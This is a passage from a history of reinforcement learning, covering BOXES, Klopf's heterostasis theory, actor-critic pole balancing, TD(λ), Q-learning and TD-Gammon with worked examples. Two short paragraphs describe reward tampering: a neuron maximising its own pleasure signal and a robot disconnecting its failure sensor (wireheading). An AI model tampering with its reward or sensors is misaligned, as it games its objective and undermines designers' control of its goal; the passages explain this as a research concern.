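In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers described two further learners. One was GLEE, the Game Learning Expectimaxing Engine, which also played noughts and crosses. Expectimax is like minimax but averages over the opponent's possible replies instead of assuming the worst one. It therefore needs an estimate of the expected result, which MENACE never formed.

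The other learner was BOXES, which applied the idea behind the matchboxes to an engineering problem. In the task Michie (1982) describes, a motor drives a cart along a straight track with a stop at each end, and a pole hinged to the cart can fall forward or backward along the track. Twenty times a second, the program chooses whether to drive the cart left or right. Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had used a similar task in 1964, but their controller learned from a teacher who could already balance the pole. BOXES could learn by trial and error, with failure as its only feedback, when the pole fell or the cart hit a stop.

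Noughts and crosses has a few hundred distinct positions, whereas a moving pole can be in infinitely many states. Michie and Chambers made the problem finite by dividing four measurements into ranges, namely the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Each combination of ranges was a box. Three ranges for each measurement, for instance, would give 3⁴ = 81 boxes. The program treats all the states in a box alike, so the designer has to choose ranges narrow enough that one action suits every state in the box.

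Every trial ended in failure, so the program used the time to failure as its score. As UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* explains, each box holds a current setting, left or right, and four running totals. Left life is the sum of the times to failure after a left decision, and left usage is the number of such decisions. The other two totals do the same for right. After each trial, the program shrinks the old totals slightly before adding the new figures. This makes sense because a time to failure also depends on the settings of all the other boxes, which may have changed since.

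As an example with invented numbers, suppose a box is set to left. Its left life is 20 seconds over 5 uses, an average of 4.0 seconds, and its average for right is 3.5. In the next trial the cart and pole enter the box once, and the pole falls 1 second later. If the old totals shrink by a tenth, then

left life: 0.9 × 20 + 1 = 19

left usage: 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5

The new average for left is 19/5.5, or about 3.45 seconds. Both totals for right shrink by the same factor, so its average stays at 3.5 seconds, and the box switches to right if the two averages are compared directly.

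Decisions made just before a failure get short times and earlier ones get long times, so BOXES doesn't need a bead schedule to put more blame on recent decisions. A box that the cart and pole enter only when the pole is already falling will have short times for both actions, but this does no harm because the program compares left with right only within the same box.

These averages are also estimates of what will follow an action, so BOXES was closer than MENACE to having a value function. But it learned them only from completed trials, not by comparing successive estimates.

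Michie later called the tests successful and the task hard. BOXES could also learn the task from a human tutor. When it learned by trial and error, feedback became rarer as its balancing improved. A pole that stays up for one minute gives the program a single failure after 1,200 decisions, and one that stays up for an hour gives a single failure after 72,000. In 1983, another learner reduced the wait for feedback on the same task by predicting failure before it happened.

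## Pole balancing to Q-learning: how reward maximisation became the definition of the problem

The learner that predicted failure came out of a project to test a theory about the brain. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, proposed that animals and their neurons seek to maximise something. Most theorists then thought that both sought to keep things steady. By 1998, a small number of researchers had arrived at a general problem in which an agent must learn, by trial and error, to maximise a sum of rewards. Samuel and Michie had each built programs with their own measure of a good result, but a textbook published that year could treat all of these programs as attempts at this problem.

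### Homeostasis and heterostasis

The older view came from physiology. Claude Bernard proposed the concept of homeostasis in 1859, and Walter Cannon later named it. A homeostatic system keeps essential variables, such as body temperature, at levels that let it keep functioning. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the temperature is right. Theorists of feedback extended the idea to behaviour as a whole. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, cited Ross Ashby, who thought homeostasis was the goal of much and perhaps all normal adult behaviour, and J. Z. Young, who thought the most important fact about living things was that they stay alive.

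Klopf argued that homeostasis is only a subgoal and that the primary goal is heterostasis, a condition in which some internal variable is at its maximum. A heterostat moves toward the maximum but may never reach it, partly because the highest attainable level changes with the surroundings. Animals still need homeostasis, such as eating and keeping warm, because they must stay alive to maximise anything. Klopf also used the theory to explain curiosity. He thought that animals need stimulation and have to look for new stimuli because familiar ones lose their effect.

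The variable in Klopf's theory was pleasure minus pain. For a neuron, he identified pleasure with depolarisation, a change in voltage that makes the neuron more likely to fire, and pain with hyperpolarisation, which makes it less likely to fire. He reasoned by analogy that nervous systems resemble societies, so neurons may resemble people, who pursue happiness, as Aristotle said. Klopf admitted that this argument was not rigorous, and he relied for support on experiments that his theory seemed to explain. By "seeking a goal" he meant only that feedback moves a system toward a particular state.

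Klopf also proposed a mechanism in which the synapses that were active just before a neuron fires become "eligible" for change. If further excitation follows within a few seconds, the eligible excitatory synapses become stronger, so the same inputs are more likely to make the neuron fire again. If inhibition follows, the eligible inhibitory synapses become stronger instead. This is Thorndike's Law of Effect applied to a single cell. Klopf suggested that the strengthening would be greatest after a delay of about 400 milliseconds, as in experiments on Pavlovian conditioning.

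Klopf saw that a neuron could increase its pleasure without learning anything useful. If it set its inhibitory weights to zero and its excitatory weights to their upper limits, its inputs would produce as much excitation as possible whatever it did. He designed the learning rule to prevent this, because such a strategy gave no basis for learning or survival. Later theorists worried about agents that tamper with their reward signal in a similar way.

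Some of Klopf's claims went well beyond his evidence. He said that families, cities and nations must also be heterostats because the people in them are. But a group of maximisers need not maximise anything itself, because people who each pursue their own good can leave everyone worse off, as when fishermen empty a shared lake.

The mathematical difference between the two views is also smaller than Klopf's contrast suggests. An engineer can turn a steady-state goal into a maximisation problem by giving the highest score to the desired state. For a body temperature T, the score −(T − 37)² is greatest at 37 degrees. Maximisation can also express goals with no natural set point, such as winning as many games as possible, so it is a more general way to state a problem, even if Klopf was wrong about neurons.

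### The Massachusetts project

Klopf persuaded the Air Force to fund a test of his ideas at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto was a postdoctoral researcher. Richard Sutton, then a student, found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and wrote to him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Massachusetts. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls thinking Klopf's hypothesis was "kind of a crazy idea", because researchers then treated neurons as logic gates. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) reports on the project's first three years, from September 1977 to August 1980.

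The project began with a search through earlier research. Barto was surprised to find that most machine learning researchers had stopped studying trial and error, often without noticing. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network whose units behaved much like Klopf's neurons, but their next paper was entirely about classifying patterns. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff compared their learning rule to a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error, although it was a form of supervised learning. Barto and his colleagues concluded that the learning Klopf described was different and had been neglected.

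### The actor and the critic

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, returned to the task BOXES had learned, balancing a pole on a moving cart. As with BOXES, the possible states were divided into boxes, 162 in all, and the program chose between pushing the cart left or right. It had no equations describing how the cart and pole moved. Its only feedback was a signal of −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of the track, and 0 at every other step.

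The program had two parts, now called the actor and the critic. The actor chose the pushes. The critic learned a prediction p for each box, which became more negative as failure became more likely or closer. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, set out the equations for the method, which they tested at a research institute in Michigan. At each step the critic combines the external signal r with its last two predictions to produce an internal signal:

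r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1)

This is the temporal-difference error, with p as the estimate of value. The critic uses it to correct its predictions, and the actor uses it to change its choices.

In an example with invented predictions, the critic predicts −0.2 for one box and −0.6 for the next, and γ is 0.95. The pole is still up, so r is 0, and r̂ is 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.2 = −0.37. The actor receives a penalty before any failure occurs. If the cart and pole later move back from the second box to the first, r̂ is 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = +0.41. The actor receives a reward for recovering from a dangerous tilt, although the external signal is never positive.

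When the pole falls, there is no new box, so p(t) is 0. A failure from the box with a prediction of −0.6 gives r̂ = −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. If the critic had predicted −1, r̂ would be 0 and the failure would change nothing. By then, negative values of r̂ would already have penalised the earlier pushes that led to the fall.

For each box the actor keeps a weight w. It adds random noise to the weight and pushes right if the result is zero or more, and left if it is negative. Each weight then changes according to

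w(t+1) = w(t) + α r̂(t) e(t)

Here e is the eligibility of the latest push in that box, a fading record that the program adapted from Klopf's eligible synapses:

e(t+1) = δe(t) + (1 − δ)y(t)x(t)

The value of y is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, while x is 1 for the current box and 0 for every other box. If δ is 0.9 and e starts at 0, a push to the right raises e to 0.1. If the cart and pole then leave the box, e falls to 0.09 and 0.081 over the next two steps. A negative r̂ during this time lowers the weight and makes a push to the right less likely on the next visit. Recent pushes therefore receive more of the blame than earlier ones.

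According to Politis and Licata, BOXES balanced the pole in the Massachusetts simulation for an average of about 4,000 steps after about 100 trials, or about 80 seconds at 50 steps a second. The actor-critic program balanced it for more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes, before completing its hundredth trial. Michie and Chambers's own version of BOXES had balanced the pole for 72,000 steps, but only after 600 trials. The actor-critic program probably learned faster because the critic gave the actor feedback at almost every step, whereas BOXES learned only when it failed.

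Politis and Licata reported an error in the Massachusetts program. When they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within a single time step, so the program had no chance to learn. They lengthened the pole in their own simulation from 0.25 to 10 metres and kept the other settings. The actor-critic program then balanced it for more than 10,000 steps in its 28th trial, and runs with different random noise gave similar results. This is good evidence that the method works, but a 10-metre pole falls much more slowly, so the test does little to confirm the size of the original advantage over BOXES.

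The method also worked on a real pendulum. Jervis and Fallside (1992) tested the controller in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, and its performance improved as it learned. They described balancing as a by-product of avoiding the cost signal. This also describes the 1983 program accurately, because its feedback contained no measure of balance.

The discount factor also helped define the goal. With γ = 0.95, failure on the next step gives a return of −1 and failure on the twentieth step gives −0.95¹⁹, or about −0.38, so a later failure is better. If γ were 1 and the pole were certain to fall eventually, every policy would have a return of −1, whether it balanced the pole for a second or an hour. The task fit Ashby's older theory of homeostasis too, because success meant keeping a few variables within fixed limits.

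### Temporal differences and the random walk

The 1983 program combined prediction with control, which made the critic hard to study on its own. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) removed the actor and treated prediction as a separate problem. The outcome to be predicted could be anything, such as Saturday's weather or the number of pieces left at the end of a game, and the method did not need a reward or a goal.

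A supervised learner waits for the outcome and compares every earlier prediction with it. Sutton showed that a learner can make the same corrections without waiting, because the error in any prediction is the sum of the changes in prediction that follow it. Suppose a forecaster gives Saturday a 0.50 chance of rain, then 0.75, then 0.60, and it rains, which counts as 1. The first forecast was too low by 0.50, which is the sum of the later changes (+0.25, −0.15 and +0.40). The learner can apply each change as it happens, provided it keeps a record of which weights contributed to the earlier predictions.

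Sutton then let this memory fade. In his procedure, called TD(λ), the weights change by

Δw(t) = α [P(t+1) − P(t)] e(t)

e(t) = λe(t−1) + ∇P(t)

P(t) is the prediction at time t, and the actual outcome replaces P(t+1) at the end. The gradient ∇P(t) measures how much each weight affects the current prediction. In a table with one weight per state, the gradient is 1 for the current state's weight and 0 for the rest. The eligibility trace e adds up these gradients and multiplies the older ones by λ, a number from 0 to 1, at each step.

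TD(1) gives all earlier predictions full credit for a change. When predictions are weighted sums of features, as in Samuel's polynomial, TD(1) makes the same total corrections over a sequence as Widrow and Hoff's supervised rule. TD(0), the simple rule from the noughts-and-crosses example, corrects only the latest prediction. Suppose a game passes through positions D, E and F and ends in a win. If all three estimates start at 0.50 and α is 0.1, the new estimates depend on λ as follows.

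| λ | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

A later prediction can be a better training target than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrated this with a game in which a player reaches a new position, then a familiar one that leads to a loss 90% of the time, and then wins by luck. A supervised learner treats the new position as a winning one, while a TD(0) learner moves its estimate toward the 10% chance of winning from the familiar position. The TD estimate is probably better, because luck in the last few moves does not affect it. Sutton noted that this reasoning fails if the familiar position always leads to a win when it follows the new one. The TD learner is then using misleading information, because the chance of winning depends on the route to the position, which violates the Markov assumption.

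Sutton tested the method on a random walk along a row of seven states, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves one state left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The learner predicts the probability of finishing at G, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 for states B to F. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of λ.

In the first experiment, Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing. TD(0) had the lowest average error and TD(1), the supervised method, had the highest. This was unexpected because the supervised method is known to minimise error on the training data. But Sutton measured error against the true probabilities, which can only be estimated roughly from ten walks. He proved that under these conditions, TD(0) reaches the predictions that would be correct if the transition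 frequencies in the training data were the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, the learner saw each set only once. The best value of λ was then about 0.3, and TD(1) was again the worst. TD(0) was no longer the best, because it moves information from the end of a walk back only one state at a time. These results are clear, but the walk is very simple and has exactly the Markov structure that TD learning exploits.

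Sutton also proved that under suitable conditions the average predictions of TD(0) converge to the correct values as the learner sees more sequences. He noted that nobody had previously proved this for any TD method. Ian Witten had come close in 1977, while working on adaptive control of Markov decision processes. Witten's rule was the TD update for tasks in which rewards can arrive at any step:

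V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Samuel's delta had no such reward term. According to Sutton and Barto, Witten's paper appears to be the earliest publication of a TD learning rule. Witten also sketched a convergence proof, but Sutton found that many steps were missing and that the theorem appeared to be false.

### An animal inside a Markov decision process

Chris Watkins describes in *Reinforcement Learning: some history* how he found the connection between the 1983 program and optimal control. In 1987 he was working on expert systems at Philips in England, after an unsuccessful attempt at a PhD on how children's intelligence develops. At a workshop in California, he interrupted a talk that bored him to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. Sutton introduced himself in the coffee break and gave Watkins some papers, including the one on pole balancing.

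Watkins read that paper repeatedly on the flight home and thought some theory must explain why the algorithm worked. In the Philips library, he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. It explained how to calculate the best policy for a fully known MDP. Watkins asked what would happen if "a small animal or agent were living inside an MDP". The agent would see only its current state, the action it chose, the reward and the next state. He wanted to know whether it could still learn the best policy, and how much it would have to remember.

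His simplest answer, in his 1989 thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, was Q-learning. The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and acts in the best way afterwards. After each step, the agent applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

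Suppose Q for moving right from the current state is 4, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The agent moves right, receives no reward and reaches a state where its estimates are 2 for left and 10 for right. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the estimate rises from 4 to 4 + 0.5 × (9 − 4) = 6.5. The update is the same even if the agent then moves left to explore, because the target uses the action with the highest estimate. The agent can therefore learn about good play even while it explores weaker moves.

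The target has the same form as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that it uses only the state that actually follows. Updates over repeated visits average over the possible next states. Storing a value for each action also makes it easier to choose one. A noughts-and-crosses program can use the rules to work out which positions its moves lead to, then compare them. A program controlling a cart has no such rules for predicting where a push will lead, but it can choose the action with the highest Q-value.

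Watkins sketched a proof that the method converges, but Peter Dayan pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1. Watkins and Dayan published a complete proof in 1992. The proof requires a separate stored value for each state and action, unlimited trials of every action in every state, and a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate.

In practice, a learner cannot try everything without limit. Watkins uses Q-learning on a grid of 500 by 500 squares to show students what can go wrong. The learner takes a random action a tenth of the time and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Partway through training, it habitually follows paths that are not the best. If its initial estimates are too high instead of too low, it explores far too much, which is harmless on this grid but a problem on a larger one. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning provides only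 half an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration.

Control theory gave reinforcement learning a mathematical statement of its goal. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple, direct method of adaptive optimal control. "Direct" means that the learner improves its policy without first building a model of the system. They distinguished tracking problems, in which a controller keeps a system close to a reference, from optimisation problems, in which it maximises or minimises some quantity. Klopf had made a similar distinction between homeostasis and heterostasis.

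A year later, in *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1992) defined the subject as learning which actions to take to maximise a scalar reward (a single number). He called Q-learning the best understood and most widely used algorithm in the field. He also remarked that psychologists did not use the exact term "reinforcement learning", so engineers were free to adopt it.

### The conventions of 1996 and 1998

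*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, published by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore in 1996, defined the field by the problem facing an agent that must learn from trial and error in a changing environment. The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook did the same in 1998. Under this definition, any method that could solve the problem counted as reinforcement learning, whether it used a critic, Q-values or a search through complete policies.

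The survey assumed that the agent should maximise some long-run measure of reward, but showed that the choice of measure matters. In its example, an agent chooses between three options, each of which gives no reward at first and then a steady reward at every step.

| Option | Total over five steps | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step from the third step | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
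| 10 per step from the sixth step | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| 11 per step from the seventh step | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

Each measure favours a different option, although the rewards are the same. A designer who writes down only the rewards has therefore not fully specified the goal. The survey also assumed a stationary environment, in which the probabilities of moving between states and receiving rewards do not change. This assumption fails in games where the opponent is also learning.

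Sutton and Barto's rule for designers is that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should therefore receive a reward for winning, but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Samuel's fixed piece-advantage term broke this rule. Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to win into the initial policy or value function instead, where experience can correct it.

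The rule assumes that the designer can say what winning is and detect it. The rules of chess define a win and how to recognise one, but a designer who wants a robot to tidy a room has to decide what counts as tidy. The rule also assumes that the agent will reach a rewarded outcome often enough to learn from it. An untrained pole balancer fails within seconds, so it gets plenty of feedback. A chess program that plays at random against a strong opponent may never win, so its designer has a reason to break the rule and reward intermediate progress.

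Another convention places the source of the reward in the environment. An agent may know everything about its environment without completely controlling it. Hunger and pain arise inside an animal's body, but Sutton and Barto count the mechanisms that produce them as part of the environment, because an agent should not be able simply to decide that it has received a reward. The agent may still calculate internal signals to help it learn, as the critic did in 1983, but these do not define its task.

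Klopf's neuron had no such boundary, because the weights it adjusted also determined how much pleasure it received from its inputs. The boundary was secure in the pole-balancing simulation, since the program could only push the cart left or right. A physical robot might be able to disconnect the sensor that detects a fall. The sensor would still belong to the environment, so disconnecting it would be another way to avoid a signal of −1. Theorists later studied this possibility as wireheading.

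## TD-Gammon: backgammon learned from the final score

Most of the convergence proofs for TD learning and Q-learning applied to programs that store a separate value for every state. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, too many for a program to store or visit. Gerald Tesauro, who worked at IBM as Samuel had, applied TD learning to backgammon using a neural network to estimate the values instead of a table to store them. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he described this as apparently the first use of TD(λ) on a complex task.

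He had several reasons to expect failure. Sutton had studied prediction on its own, but a backgammon program also has to choose moves, and changes in its predictions alter the games it learns from. Nobody knew whether such a program would converge. It might also settle on predictions that were consistent with one another and with its own weak play, much as Samuel's program might have settled on counting squares.

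TD-Gammon learned to play at a strong intermediate level from only the rules and the final score. Tesauro then added hand-designed features and a little look-ahead, and later versions came close to the best human players.

### The rules and the stakes

Each player has 15 checkers, and the players roll dice to move them in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first player to take all 15 off the board wins. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the far end of the board. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there.

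A normal win is worth one point. A player who wins before the opponent has taken off any checkers wins a gammon, worth two, or in rare cases a backgammon, worth three. Players can also raise the stakes during a game with a doubling cube. When one player offers to double, the other must accept or give up the current stake.

The dice make deep search impractical. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counted 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, or roughly 400 continuations per ply, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A strong program therefore needed a very good evaluation function. Programmers usually tried to write one with the help of experts, but this was difficult, and the experts had changed their minds about much of the game over the previous 20 years.

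### The board as 198 numbers

TD-Gammon's evaluation function was a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights. In the 1992 experiments, its input described the board in 198 numbers. Each player had four numbers for each of the 24 points. The first three stood for one, two and three checkers, and the fourth for any checkers beyond three. These made up 192 of the numbers. The other six recorded whose turn it was, how many checkers each side had taken off, and how many were waiting to re-enter after a hit. Separate inputs for one and two checkers are useful because a single checker can be hit, while two on the same point stop the opponent from landing there.

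The inputs fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and maps the sum x to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The output units do the same with the values of the hidden units. A network with 198 inputs, 40 hidden units and four outputs has 198 × 40 + 40 × 4 = 8,080 weights, not counting constant terms.

The hidden units let the value of one feature depend on the others, which Samuel's polynomial could not do. Tesauro's example is the 7 point, just outside a player's home quadrant. It is worth holding early in the game, when it blocks the opponent and gives other checkers a place to land. Once all the player's other checkers are home, the ones left on the 7 point are a liability.

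### Four outcomes and one number

The four outputs estimated the probabilities of a normal win for White (p₁), a gammon for White (p₂), a normal win for Black (p₃) and a gammon for Black (p₄). Tesauro left out the triple win because it was so rare. At the end of the game, the program received a reward with four matching components, 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. It received no reward for hitting a blot or being ahead in the race. Tesauro pointed out that his program had no fixed intermediate goal, whereas Samuel had needed one, piece advantage.

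To choose a move, the program combined the four estimates into a single number, the points White could expect to win. Backgammon players call this the equity:

equity = p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.10, the equity is 0.45 + 0.20 − 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.10 points. If another move leads to probabilities of 0.55, 0.02, 0.33 and 0.10, White would win 57% of the time instead of 55%, but the equity would be only 0.55 + 0.04 − 0.33 − 0.20 = +0.06. TD-Gammon would choose the first move, while a program that counted only wins would choose the second. The difference comes from the 2s in the formula, which reflect the stakes people play for.

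Tesauro trained the network without the doubling cube, so it learned to maximise points in a game with fixed stakes. When experts play for money, they can use the cube to double the stakes during the game. After training, Tesauro added a separate algorithm that put the network's estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

### Training by self-play

During training, the network chose the moves for both sides. After each roll, it scored the position each legal move would lead to, and the program played the move with the best equity for the side to move. Unlike the pole-balancing program, TD-Gammon didn't need a separate actor, because it could use the rules to work out where each move led. It also made no exploratory moves.

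After each move, the program changed the weights by Sutton's TD(λ) rule, here with the eligibility trace written out as a sum:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k)

The sum runs over all positions k from 1 to t, and Y(t) is one of the network's outputs for the position at time t. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with hidden units, calculates the gradients ∇Y(k). The program applied the rule to each of the four outputs and added up the changes. Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. The rule has no discount factor.

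As an example with invented numbers, suppose the estimated probability of a normal win for White is 0.50 in the third position of a game and 0.60 in the fourth. The rise of 0.10, multiplied by α, is 0.01. The program spreads this correction over the three earlier positions:

position 3: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

position 2: 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007

position 1: 0.01 × 0.7² = 0.0049

It then multiplies each amount by the gradient for that position. If the gradients for one weight are 0.2 at position 3, 0.1 at position 2 and −0.1 at position 1, the weight changes by 0.002 + 0.0007 − 0.00049 = 0.00221. Position 1 reduces the total because a higher weight would have lowered the estimate there. Every weight in a network affects the estimates for many positions, so the program can estimate the value of positions that have never come up in play, unlike a table, where each correction affects only positions that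 have.

After the last move, the reward replaces Y(t+1). If White wins a normal game and the last estimate for that result was 0.90, the error is +0.10. This step ties the predictions to the actual results of games, which Sutton and Barto thought Samuel's method failed to do.

The weights started at random values, so the networks played very badly at first. Their early games often lasted several hundred moves and sometimes several thousand, compared with 50 to 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games, the networks had learned to hit blots, avoid leaving their own and build protected points, all of which a weighted sum of the inputs can express. Ideas that depend on context, such as the changing value of the 7 point, took tens of thousands of games to learn.

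Tesauro later stopped spreading corrections for most of his training, setting λ to 0. According to *PureTD* (2026), a paper on a new backgammon program, he reported in his 2002 review of the project that this worked about as well as small positive values of λ and took roughly half the computation per step.

### Experience against expert examples

Tesauro had already built backgammon programs that learned from experts. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on positions that a human expert had scored. A later program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games. Its input included the raw board and features that encoded expert concepts. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

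Tesauro also trained networks with the same 198 raw inputs on more than 15,000 expert examples. He tested these and the self-taught networks against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat in about 40% of games and experts in about 75%. Untrained networks won about 1%. The best expert-trained network won 59.4%, and the best self-taught one, with 40 hidden units and 200,000 games of training, won 66.2%. The self-taught network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one. It tied with Neurogammon over another 10,000 games, even though Neurogammon had the hand-made features. Boyan (1992) independently confirmed Tesauro's results in a master's thesis.

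The self-taught network played poorly once the two sides had passed each other and the game became a race, choosing the right move in only about 65% of test positions. The tests against Gammontool did not reveal this weakness because Gammontool's algorithm played out the race for both players.

On 500 positions from earlier in the game, it also agreed with the expert less often than the expert-trained network did. Tesauro considered actual games the better test. He noticed that the expert-trained network copied its teacher's preference for blocking, which often led to complicated positions that it could not judge. A network that learns from its own games trains on the positions its style of play produces.

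These results answer Allen Newell's doubt that "win, lose, or draw" carries enough information to learn from. Tesauro estimated that each game supplies one bit of information, or two if gammons count, and that several thousand weights need at least four to eight bits each, so training should take tens of thousands of games. The 40-unit network needed 200,000, but an IBM workstation could play them in two weeks. Newell was thinking of the time scales available around 1960, when playing that many games would have been impractical.

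The network also made some progress on a problem Samuel never solved, which was getting a program to create its own evaluation terms. Tesauro examined the weights of two hidden units in the best network. One seemed to measure Black's lead in the race, and the other Black's chances of a successful attack.

Hand-made features still helped a lot. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the raw board input, the new network won 71% of its games against Gammontool and was still improving when his 1992 paper went to press. This combination became TD-Gammon 1.0, which later played world-class opponents. The program learned its weights from the final score, but people had designed part of its input.

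### Good moves from poor predictions

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although the choice between two good moves usually depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro explained that the candidate moves all start from the same position and lead to similar ones, so the network tends to make nearly the same error for each, and the errors cancel when the moves are compared.

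He illustrated the point with two moves whose true probabilities of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. One network estimates 0.842 and 0.843, which is very accurate, but it picks the wrong move. Another estimates 0.719 and 0.621 and picks the right one.

TD learning reduces prediction errors, but play can also get worse as predictions improve. Tesauro saw this in a simplified task where both sides were only removing their last checkers. Prediction errors kept falling throughout training, apart from random fluctuations, but the quality of the moves usually peaked after tens of thousands of games and then declined. He did not see this decline in the full game. However, *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, a report probably from 1999 that appeared online in 2025, found that TD training in backgammon could leave networks with inferior policies. A smaller learning rate or a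 larger λ weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

Doubling is a harder test of the estimates than choosing a move, because a player has to decide whether a position is good enough in absolute terms, so errors shared by all the candidate moves no longer cancel. This may be one reason Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played against TD-Gammon, noticed small mistakes in its use of the doubling cube.

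### Matches and opening play

Tesauro tested three versions of TD-Gammon against some of the world's best players.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had trained for much longer than version 1.0 and also searched two plies ahead, so learning does not account for all the improvement. Luck also strongly affects the result of a few dozen games. Robertie trailed throughout the last session and took the lead only in the final game. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by only 8 points in 1998.

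Robertie analysed individual moves by version 2.1 and judged it to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of its games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own, though he could still beat it in technical positions where a person can calculate the answer. Chess programs of the time, by contrast, were stronger at calculation than at positional judgement.

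TD-Gammon also changed how experts play the opening. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The checker was likely to be hit, but if it survived, the player could soon build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead split its two back checkers, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by the program that supported splitting. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

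The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. A rollout counts actual results, so it is better evidence than the network's direct estimate, but it is not fully independent because TD-Gammon played both sides. If TD-Gammon played slotted positions badly, the rollout would make slotting look worse than it was. Tesauro's response to this kind of concern was that rollouts had proved reliable in most normal positions, even with weaker programs. The tournament successes are a separate, informal check.

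### How the dice help

Tesauro attributed part of this success to the dice. He argued that they make backgammon unusually easy to learn by self-play because they force the program into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, the program might keep repeating a narrow range of play and never discover its weaknesses. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore were surprised that always playing the move that looked best was adequate for TD-Gammon, since researchers had published many examples in which this leads to poor learning.

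Dice also help games end. Checkers move only forward unless they are hit, so even random players finish eventually and the program receives its reward. Without dice, two untrained networks could shuffle pieces back and forth forever. Chance also makes the value of a position change more smoothly, which makes it easier for a network to learn. A small change to a backgammon position usually makes a small change to the probability of winning, while moving one chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss.

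*TDLeaf(lambda)*, a paper on combining TD learning with search, said that a program can compete with people at backgammon without looking far ahead. This means either that deep search is of little use in the game or that people are bad at searching deeply. The paper described the first explanation as doubtful, because later versions of TD-Gammon gained a lot from searching three plies.

### A learner that made no predictions

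Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, of Brandeis University, suspected that the game and the use of self-play explained most of TD-Gammon's success. They tested this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998) with a much simpler method, hill-climbing. Their network had 197 inputs describing the board, 20 hidden units and one output that ranked positions, with 3,980 weights in total, all starting at zero.

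The program treated this network as the champion. In each round, it made a challenger by copying the champion and adding a little random noise to every weight. The two networks then played two pairs of games. Both games in a pair used the same sequence of dice rolls, with the order of play reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won at least three of the four games, the program moved the champion's weights slightly toward the challenger's:

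champion ← 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

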